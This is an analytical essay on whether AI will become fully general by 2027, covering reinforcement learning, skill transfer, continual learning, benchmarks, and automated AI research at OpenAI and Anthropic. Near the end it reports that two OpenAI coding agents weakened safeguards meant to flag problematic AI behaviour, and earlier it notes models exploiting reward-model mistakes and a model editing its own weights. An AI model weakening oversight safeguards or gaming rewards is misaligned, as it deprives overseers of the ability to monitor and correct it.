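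| C | 9 of 12 | all pass | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| D | 12 of 12 | one fails | 0 | −1.34 |

Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in B and C become more likely and those in A and D less likely. It repeats this with new tasks, and limits each adjustment so that a single group of attempts can't change the model too much. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, as long as it succeeds at least partly some of the time.

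If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often on hard tasks when the only grades are pass and fail. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. Partial credit avoids much of this problem because failed attempts that come closer to succeeding get higher rewards.

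### Why code and mathematics benefit most

Mehta and colleagues' training run used nearly 14,000 attempts, which was practical because a computer can run a test suite in minutes. Suppose a company wanted to train an AI in the same way to manage a café, and needed two months of trading to grade each attempt. Making that many attempts at once would take nearly 14,000 cafés. Even then, a single figure for two months' profit would hardly show which of several thousand decisions had been good.

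Mathematics has the same advantages as code. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. By contrast, a manager may never find out whether a decision was right, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Wiblin reports that METR and many others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest.

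Commercial incentives also favor programming. Programmers are expensive, so companies will pay a lot for AI that codes, and coding ability helps AI companies with their own research. AI's lead in programming is therefore partly a result of where AI companies have spent their money, and they could spend it elsewhere.

They can also train AI on work that no program can grade. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second AI, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. It can then score millions of new answers. But the model being trained may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The AI judge in the Remote Labor Index, for example, accepted an attractive picture in place of a sound 3D model, so training against such a judge would teach an AI to make attractive pictures.

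### How far the gains spread

If training on code also made a model a better manager, the shortage of feedback in management would matter much less. In July 2026 Wiblin called the size of such spillovers one of the main unknowns in forecasting AGI, and suspected that the leading companies had measured them privately. Several 2026 studies give partial answers, mostly from models far smaller than the leading ones.

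Skills spread from one kind of programming to another. Mehta and colleagues trained the model on their 1,700 tasks, then tested it on six outside coding benchmarks, and it improved on all of them. Its success rate on one set of difficult command-line tasks rose from 67.4% to 82%. On SWE-Marathon, a set of large projects that experts estimate would take people up to 400 hours, its success rate rose from 1 in 20 to 5 in 20, though none of the training tasks were nearly that long.

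The researchers compared the model's attempts before and after training. Before training, it usually came close to success. Its median failed attempt on one benchmark passed 86% of the target tests, but it would forget a requirement or test only the cases its code already handled. After training, it planned its tests from the requirements and kept track of what had to keep working. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had acquired "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge. That would be useful in almost any job. However, the researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training tasks, and 20 projects are too few to measure an improvement precisely.

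*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same habits across different kinds of work. The researchers trained a model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers, with no software engineering. Its success rate on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran formal tests in 73% of its coding attempts, up from 38%, though nobody had rewarded it for testing code. The cause is uncertain because, before the reinforcement learning, the model had imitated 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model and may have copied some of these habits. The researchers also did only one full run. A program could grade both the office tasks and the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that no program can grade.

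Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested that harder case. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 requests each. One copy trained on competition mathematics, scored by an automatic checker, and another on open-ended conversation, scored by a reward model. This table gives scores in percent. In the two conversation tests, another AI compares the model's answers with those of a reference model.

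| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved coding as much as training on conversation did. It improved conversation less than direct training did, producing 45% of the gain as measured by AlpacaEval and 71% as measured by Arena-Hard. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to close the gap, because another model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions got almost the same conversation scores. These percentages may also overstate how much training on mathematics helps conversation, because the starting model had barely learned to answer requests. Part of its improvement probably came from learning to give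 a proper answer, which the leading models can already do.

The result in the other direction fits poorly with the premise. The copy trained on conversation never had its answers checked against correct ones, yet it did about as well at mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. Automatic checking still helped a little on the hardest competition problems, but a good reward model can evidently replace it for much of the rest, at least in small models.

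Other studies found that gains in one field may not spread to others at all. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* compares more than 20 open reasoning models and reports that most that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other fields. For *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

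Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies a model uses, such as searching through every case, working backwards from the goal, or simplifying the problem with algebra. Training makes the strategies that work on the training problems more common on every kind of task. The model then gets better at tasks that need those strategies and worse at tasks that need the ones it now uses less. The two models tended to use different strategies before training, so the same training could help one and harm the other.

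An AI company therefore can't assume that training on code will improve a model's judgment, but it can test for this and adjust the mix of training tasks. Companies have good reason to do so, and the leading models have improved at many things at once. The premise is right that training improves checkable skills most, but it would be wrong to conclude that other skills don't improve.

### Continual learning and memory

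Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model's release. An employee who makes a mistake in March can avoid repeating it in April without anyone writing it down, but a language model normally can't, because its weights stay fixed after release. The usual workarounds are searchable notes and a long context, where context is the text a model can take into account at once. *Continual Learning*, an explanation from late 2025, points out that information disappears when the context overflows. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that the leading models' context could hold about a week's worth of experience, and listed learning over longer periods among the things the models did worse than almost all people.

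Saved notes let an agent look up a client's preferences, and with good notes the leading models can learn ARC-AGI-3's games. But some of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. A doctor with twenty years' practice may recognize a seriously ill patient at a glance without being able to state the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues put long-term memory storage first among AI's "critical deficits in foundational cognitive machinery".

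The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it. One difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for new material damages what they stored before. Another is that millions of customers normally share the same weights, so an AI company can't store one client's secrets in them. It would need a separate copy of the model, or at least a small add-on, for each customer.

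Researchers disagree about how hard forgetting is to cure. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" with a method he and Javed have worked on. He also says that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any model of it, so any agent's knowledge will be wrong in places and need constant correction. If so, even an agent with perfect notes would need to keep learning.

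*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) describes a November experiment in which an open model with 27 billion parameters received access to its own weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model worked out why it was failing, edited the weights responsible, tested the edits on practice problems and kept those that helped. One edit raised its accuracy on problems it had never seen by 6.6 percentage points. Over eight consecutive sessions, its accuracy only rose. In one family of models, only the largest improved, while the smaller ones either made no edit or damaged themselves. The leading models may well be better at improving themselves.

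Liu's model still relied on grades. A new employee gets few grades, and has to work out from a client's tone that a report missed the point. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) studies a skill closer to this one, in which a model learns to read an earlier attempt, draw lessons from it and pass them on for a second attempt. The researchers trained this skill only on mathematics, but it also helped in text-based games and in following instructions. The lessons stay in the context and leave the weights unchanged, so the method amounts to better note-taking. The result suggests that training on checkable problems can at least improve how a model learns from experience.

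Continual learning is the best example of an ability that near-term systems may lack. Research on it is promising, but nobody has published evidence that a leading model gets better at a job month after month the way a person does.

### Learning from few examples

People can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* cites this as an example of sample efficiency, along with finding the rule in an ARC puzzle and learning a new job. It also suggests that "sample efficiency" may be a crude label for several different abilities. Later results support this, because models have become very good at some of these tasks and remain poor at others.

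Joscha Bach's complaint that language models need to read the whole internet is a fair criticism of pretraining. But a released model, like an adult, already has knowledge to draw on when it starts a new task. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn unfamiliar games, so the best models can now learn from very little within a short task.

Training a new skill into the weights falls somewhere in between. Yin and colleagues found that practice on 1,000 prompts produced most of the gains in mathematics and coding. A keen student might do about that many exercises in a year, though the model tried each one many times. The model could learn this quickly because pretraining had already supplied most of the knowledge it needed. It would have less to build on in a field with little written material, such as running a particular factory.

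The remaining gap is in skills that take a person weeks or months to acquire. The experience needed to learn them doesn't fit in the context, and the model's weights don't change during use. This weakness is therefore largely the same as the lack of continual learning. Solving one would probably solve much of the other, so counting them as separate obstacles makes the argument look stronger than it is.

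### Vision and reliability

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests how consistently AI can answer easy questions. It has 544 questions in groups of four, each an original and three close variants. One question shows steaming coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

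Google DeepMind tested 18 models on "Humanity's First Exam". The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they got credit only for succeeding consistently across repeated tries and variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The weakest models scored as many as 80 points lower on it than when a single success was enough.

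Models fail more often on the exam than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that people would find shocking. They required only that most people can do the tasks, so people may still make mistakes on them.

Small error rates still add up when a job requires many judgments, but repetition is an easy remedy if the errors are random. If a model that is right 97% of the time answers three times and takes the majority answer, its accuracy rises to 99.7%. The top five models reached 100% when one successful attempt was enough, so they have the necessary ability. But voting fails on any question that a model gets wrong more often than right, and it can't help with an action that can't be undone, such as sending an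 email.

People can also ask a colleague when they are unsure, which requires knowing when they might be wrong. In the spring, Todd listed this skill among the models' weaknesses, along with web navigation and dealing with people who try to cheat them. A worker who is right 97% of the time and flags most of the doubtful cases is much more useful than one who is equally confident about everything.

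Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. That figure depends partly on how many of the questions have pictures, but *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models' vision. Its 2,876 short questions cover tasks such as reading text, counting and following moving objects, and ordinary people can answer them reliably by looking.

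Evidence from everyday reasoning in words has weakened this argument. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 text questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, on which nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%. A statement on its website that they beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, had been crossed out by November 2026.

The theory that AI improves only where a program can check the answer doesn't explain its poor vision, since a count of mugs without steam is as easy to check as a sum. If lack of feedback were the cause, a company could fix the problem by producing a few hundred thousand pictures with known contents and training on them. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the trouble arises earlier, when the model converts the picture into numbers. If the steam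 is lost in that conversion, further reasoning can't recover it. Fixing this may require a better design for the visual part of the model, or much more visual training, but not a new theory of intelligence.

### Original ideas

A common form of the argument is that language models can only recombine what people have already written. Until the autumn of 2026, this was hard to refute. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. Wiblin wasn't sure what to conclude from this because of how the model did it. By his account, it listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, eliminated all but one, and pursued that one until it succeeded. The decisive technique came from a distant branch of mathematics. Few people had tried to disprove the conjecture because most believed it, and one mathematician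 who had started on the same approach gave up because it was so laborious.

Persistence and broad reading could explain that result. Wiblin said in July that he would be more impressed if a model had a flash of insight that recast the whole problem. As far as he knew, this had never happened.

On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems in a reasonable time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A construction is a mathematical object that somebody has to think up, and a new one is about as clear an example of an original idea as mathematics has.

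In November, AI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI did more than fill in the details of what experts already believed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in the same month.

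These results refute the claim that models can't originate ideas. An idea that experts failed to find in twenty years is new even if a model found it by exhaustive search. A published proof doesn't reveal whether the model had a flash of insight or tried a million constructions until one worked, but nobody judges the originality of people's ideas by that standard. Cheng and colleagues found weaker evidence of originality in a small model. After training, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of 16 answers to the same question from before training, though the original model might have used some of these strategies if it had made more attempts.

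A narrower objection remains, which is that near-term systems may lack judgment in fields where feedback is slow. Mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely, and a proof checker can tell a good idea from a bad one without error, so a model could have thousands of bad ideas and still succeed. A bad research topic or business strategy may waste months, so a model has to recognize good ones in advance. This fits METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI. Whether the objection holds depends on how much training on checkable work improves performance on other work.

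### Whether the gaps will close by the end of 2027

In October 2025, many people in the industry thought that agents would need a breakthrough before they could do real work. Wiblin recalls that guests in a series of interviews by Dwarkesh Patel said agents might need advances such as continual learning or a hundredfold improvement in reliability. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the agents of the time were slop and expected that making them work would take a decade. Two months later, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, tens of thousands of programmers were leaving agents to do substantial projects alone. Karpathy compared the new agents to a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

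As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made any progress on the supposed obstacles. He attributes the sudden change to models becoming slightly less likely to fail at each step of a long task. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent with a 1% chance of such a mistake per step finishes 37% of these projects, while one with a 0.2% chance finishes 82%. Users would consider only the second agent reliable, even though both have the same kinds of ability.

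This episode should make anyone cautious about claiming that AI can't do some job until researchers solve a particular problem. It is weaker evidence that the problems themselves will go away. A year later, the leading models still don't learn from experience as employees do. Agents became useful before these problems were solved, which the sceptics hadn't expected, but the sceptics may still be right that general AI requires solving them.

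Other gaps did narrow quickly in 2026. In the spring, Todd pointed out that the leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game, which takes several days of play. By July, one had finished it. He also listed projects of more than a couple of days among the things models couldn't do. By November, they were completing software tasks that take people a week, though not the home decorating in his example. In May or June, at least one model failed each of the original questions in Humanity's First Exam, and the best models now get nearly all of them right on one try. When a weakness shows up in a benchmark, companies have usually reduced it within a year. It is less clear that they can do this for weaknesses that are hard to benchmark, such as failing to improve over six months in a job.

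Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, make the best case that nothing fundamental is missing. Adam Khoja helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI, on which GPT-5 scored 57%. The essay, partly a response to Karpathy's view that AGI was a decade away, argues that AI is already about halfway there and that most of the rest will need only "business-as-usual research and engineering". This is a reasonable description of what vision and reliability need, but it is more speculative for memory storage, where the score stayed at zero from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

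Khoja's forecasts are compatible with the premise that the gaps will last through 2027. In a note on Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he gives a 50% chance that AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. His chance for the end of 2027 can't be higher than 50% and is presumably a good deal lower. Someone could agree that ordinary engineering will be enough and still expect it to take longer than thirteen months.

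The best-known doubters have changed their views by different amounts. Karpathy reversed his opinion of coding agents, which isn't the same as predicting AGI soon. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and he thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. Evidently he no longer believes that the missing abilities will hold AI back for long.

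Gary Marcus still predicts that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. The autumn's proofs give him little reason to change his mind, because they would barely raise AI's score on the ten-domain definition of AGI, which he helped write.

Yann LeCun has long held that AI needs a different foundation from language models, and he continues to work on an alternative. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system that LeCun helped develop. A world model predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and a robot can use those predictions to plan. This one adjusts its predictions while planning when something doesn't behave as expected, for example when an object is lighter than those it trained on. The project also shows that researchers are trying several ways to make systems learn after release, so one of them could succeed sooner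 than LeCun expects.

Specialists now disagree less than their headline dates suggest. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both would require good vision and quick learning, so he expects AI to become considerably more versatile within the next year, despite his later date for full automation.

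## Whether an uneven system could build a fully general one

The argument that near-term systems will lack versatility depends on AI companies training the systems of 2027 much as they train today's. But a system that is excellent at programming and AI research and very bad at running a café might discover the training methods that a versatile successor needs. The missing abilities would then delay AGI only for as long as the automated research took.

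*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes an early form of this idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's machine was fully general from the start, but in the modern version the AI only has to be good at building AI. AI companies call this process recursive self-improvement.

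### From an automated coder to general AI

In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project divides the route to general AI into milestones. The first is an automated coder, which requires only that AI keep improving at programming, the skill in which it has improved fastest. At that stage, people still choose the research questions and interpret the results.

The next step is a superhuman AI researcher, which would be worth more to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers. An automated coder would lead to one only if faster coding sped up research as a whole, even though experiments also need computing power. AI would also have to acquire research taste, the judgment to pick promising experiments and abandon bad ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimate that the best human researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as a typical researcher's.

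The last step before superintelligence is AGI in the group's demanding sense, an AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. This step requires versatility, so the automated researchers have to find ways to train the abilities that AI lacks, and they have to get the data. If a training method needs two months of a café's trading to grade one attempt, faster researchers won't shorten those two months. They could avoid this limit by inventing a method that learns from far fewer examples. Human brains prove that such learning is possible, but nobody knows how to reproduce it. The group assumes in its model that progress on data keeps pace with progress on methods, and Lifland suspects that a more realistic treatment would move the dates a little later.

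Training takes time too. If a company's main training run lasts three months, ten discoveries made in the run's first week may all have to wait for the next one. The group's model left out this delay until August 2026, and adding it made a very fast sequence of milestones less likely.

The forecasters have never been sure how long the whole sequence would take. By January 2026 Lifland had raised his estimate of the gap between the coding milestone and AGI from one year to three, while Kokotajlo put it at about one. In August their colleague Brendan Halstead reflected his uncertainty by capping the gap at two, five or ten years in equal shares of his simulations and leaving it uncapped in the rest. The group's November forecast, in which superhuman AI researchers and AGI could both arrive in 2027, implies that the last step could take only months. Shane Legg allows three to six years for a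 different step, from minimal to full AGI.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help, in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
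| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. So they were very uneven even within programming, the work that automated coders are supposed to take over.

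OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned what agents do well and delegated more of it, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. If they began giving agents harder problems, the success rate would understate how much the models improved.

If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, agents would complete about 87% of the tasks in both groups by December 2027. A person would still have to step in on one task in eight, and the figures only cover tasks no longer than a working day.

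They also suggest that METR's time horizons overstate what agents can do in a real research organization. The best models succeed about half the time on METR tasks that take people a working week, but OpenAI's agents failed more than half of its own tasks that take people two to four hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated those times and METR uses a different mix of work. Even so, the gap is more than tenfold, while Redwood Research estimates that horizons on AI companies' internal work are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

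OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report under the same main title, describes how people and agents divide the work. The company said it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days, under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents wrote a lot of research code and increasingly helped fix technical problems, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. But high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

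By November, agents had started to contribute ideas. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, at least the ideas the interviews covered. But they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment, though one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

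### Research tasks at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

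Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic had left the problem alone until it took little effort to fix, so the fixes were probably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

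Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the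 scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic tested models' research judgment using sessions in which its staff had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

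The overall result depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they went wrong in one decision in five, the model's suggestion would be better in about 29% of all decisions. It would be better in most decisions only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of them. Hindsight inflates the 64%, because almost any alternative looks good beside a choice that is known to have failed. It also lowers the 20%, because even an excellent scientist would have trouble improving on a choice that worked.

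Still, a model can help with judgment before it's good enough to make the decisions itself. In the example above, a researcher who asked for its suggestion every time and could recognize the better option would improve 29% of decisions, though recognizing it without hindsight is hard.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the results for August. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on over 90%. "Led" means it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Because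 Claude helped produce the ratings, a consistent bias in its judgment could affect the whole index.

### Why speeding up half the work at most doubles the speed

Even a perfect automated coder would speed up only part of AI research. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of them spent coding and five spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take five days, so automating coding alone could at most double its speed.

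If f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | That part goes 4x as fast | 20x as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.5x | 4.2x | 5x |
| 95% | 3.5x | 10.3x | 20x |

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job gets. Going from a fourfold coding speedup to a twentyfold one therefore makes little difference when coding is half the work, but a large difference when AI has also taken over most of the rest. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

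The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, which may be too pessimistic. When writing code takes almost no effort, a researcher can test five ideas instead of spending a week deciding which one is best. AI can also take over some of the checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website.

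The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output shows that its mix of work has changed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that a strict bottleneck outside coding would limit how much code a company could produce. A commenter calculated that if other work had taken half of everyone's time, output could at most double. Code output rose much more than that, so either the other work also got faster or much of the new code needed less of it. Both are probably true, but only the first would do much to speed up research.

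### Computing power and harder ideas

An AI company tests ideas by training models, so it can run out of computing power long before it runs out of ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to become to double overall progress.

Progress comes from better methods and more computing power for training. If each contributes one unit of progress a year and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total from two units a year to four takes three units from methods, so methods have to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.

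Better methods in turn require both research labor and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power)

Doubling the rate without more computing power therefore takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even more labor is needed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She says Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

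OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests a much smaller gain. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents. They evidently think six people with agents can do at least as much as ten without, or about 1.7 times as much each. Someone whose team worked ten times as fast with agents should be willing to give up 90% of it. The question was hypothetical and the two companies may differ, but it's hard to believe they differ this much. People who report a tenfold speedup may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

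The same survey gives a rough idea of how scarce computing power is. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents. If losing 30% of the computing power is as bad as losing 40% of the people, computing power matters slightly more than labor, which is close to Cotra's assumption. What happened at OpenAI in August also suggests that computing power is scarce. When new security rules cut the computing power its researchers could use for experiments with its strongest model by 59% in a week, they used most of the freed computing power on other models.

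How much this slows an automated researcher depends on whether labor can substitute for experiments. In Cotra's formula it can, so 100 times as much labor still makes methods improve ten times as fast. If researchers already ran every experiment their computers could handle and learned all they could from each, more labor would add nothing. Research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Project's milestones because better choices of experiments produce more progress from the same number of them.

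Whether automated AI research speeds itself up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose automated researchers need four months to double the efficiency of AI training, and each doubling makes them twice as fast. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes three months and the one after that just over two, so progress accelerates. If every doubling takes three times as much work, the next two take six months and nine months, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

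The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

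A doubling of speed doesn't by itself prove that AI is responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress also accelerated by about 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models. AI did little research then, so a new training method was a more likely cause. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new speedup is in addition to most of the earlier one. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the new speedup seems reasonable, given how much of Anthropic's work Claude now leads, but the public evidence can't rule out another improvement in method.

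Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert argued that AI would bring a year or more of rapid progress but no runaway acceleration. Results since then fit his prediction of rapid progress, and a single doubling of speed is compatible with both views. Another doubling in 2027 without a matching increase in computing power would be strong evidence for Cotra's extrapolation.

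### Whether good research needs versatility

Choosing research directions requires several abilities that AI is said to lack. A good research leader remembers what failed a year ago, notices when a result is too good to be true, and backs projects that may take months to succeed. If AI must be versatile before it can do this, it can't become versatile through its own research, and people will have to supply the judgment it lacks until then.

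AI research may need less versatility than most jobs of this kind. Many experiments finish within hours or days and produce a numerical result, so a company can train a model on them more easily than on managing people. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But the test covered only tasks with checkable answers, and models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI.

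The builder also doesn't need to have every ability it gives the new system. Engineers who speak no Japanese have trained models to translate it because they had text written by Japanese speakers and a way to measure success. An AI that can do AI research but knows nothing about management could likewise train a good manager if it had a reliable measure of good management. Many jobs have no such measure, so somebody has to design one, and that takes some understanding of the job.

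Anthropic argues that AI can greatly accelerate progress even without good research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. If people spent nearly all their time choosing research directions, each could guide far more work than before.

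This argument is most convincing for weaknesses that ordinary engineering can fix, such as poor vision and unreliability. It is less convincing for continual learning, which may need a new idea. Anthropic considers it possible that neither more data nor more computing power will give AI a great researcher's judgment, and that progress will stall until somebody replaces the Transformer. Making experiments easier to run would still help, because a company could try hundreds of unpromising designs that nobody would otherwise have had time to build.

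People also need to be able to trust the research that AI produces. Halstead suggests that automation may slow if companies can improve AI's technical skill faster than its honesty and its care with evidence. OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A company that has to recheck its agents' work will lose some of the time they save, and more important experiments will need more checking.

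### Large effects without full generality

An AI that could do all of a leading company's research would matter enormously even if it couldn't teach a class or run a shop. It might speed up work on new chips, medicines and weapons, and its owner could pull far ahead of rivals. All this could happen years before AGI arrives, or without AGI ever arriving.

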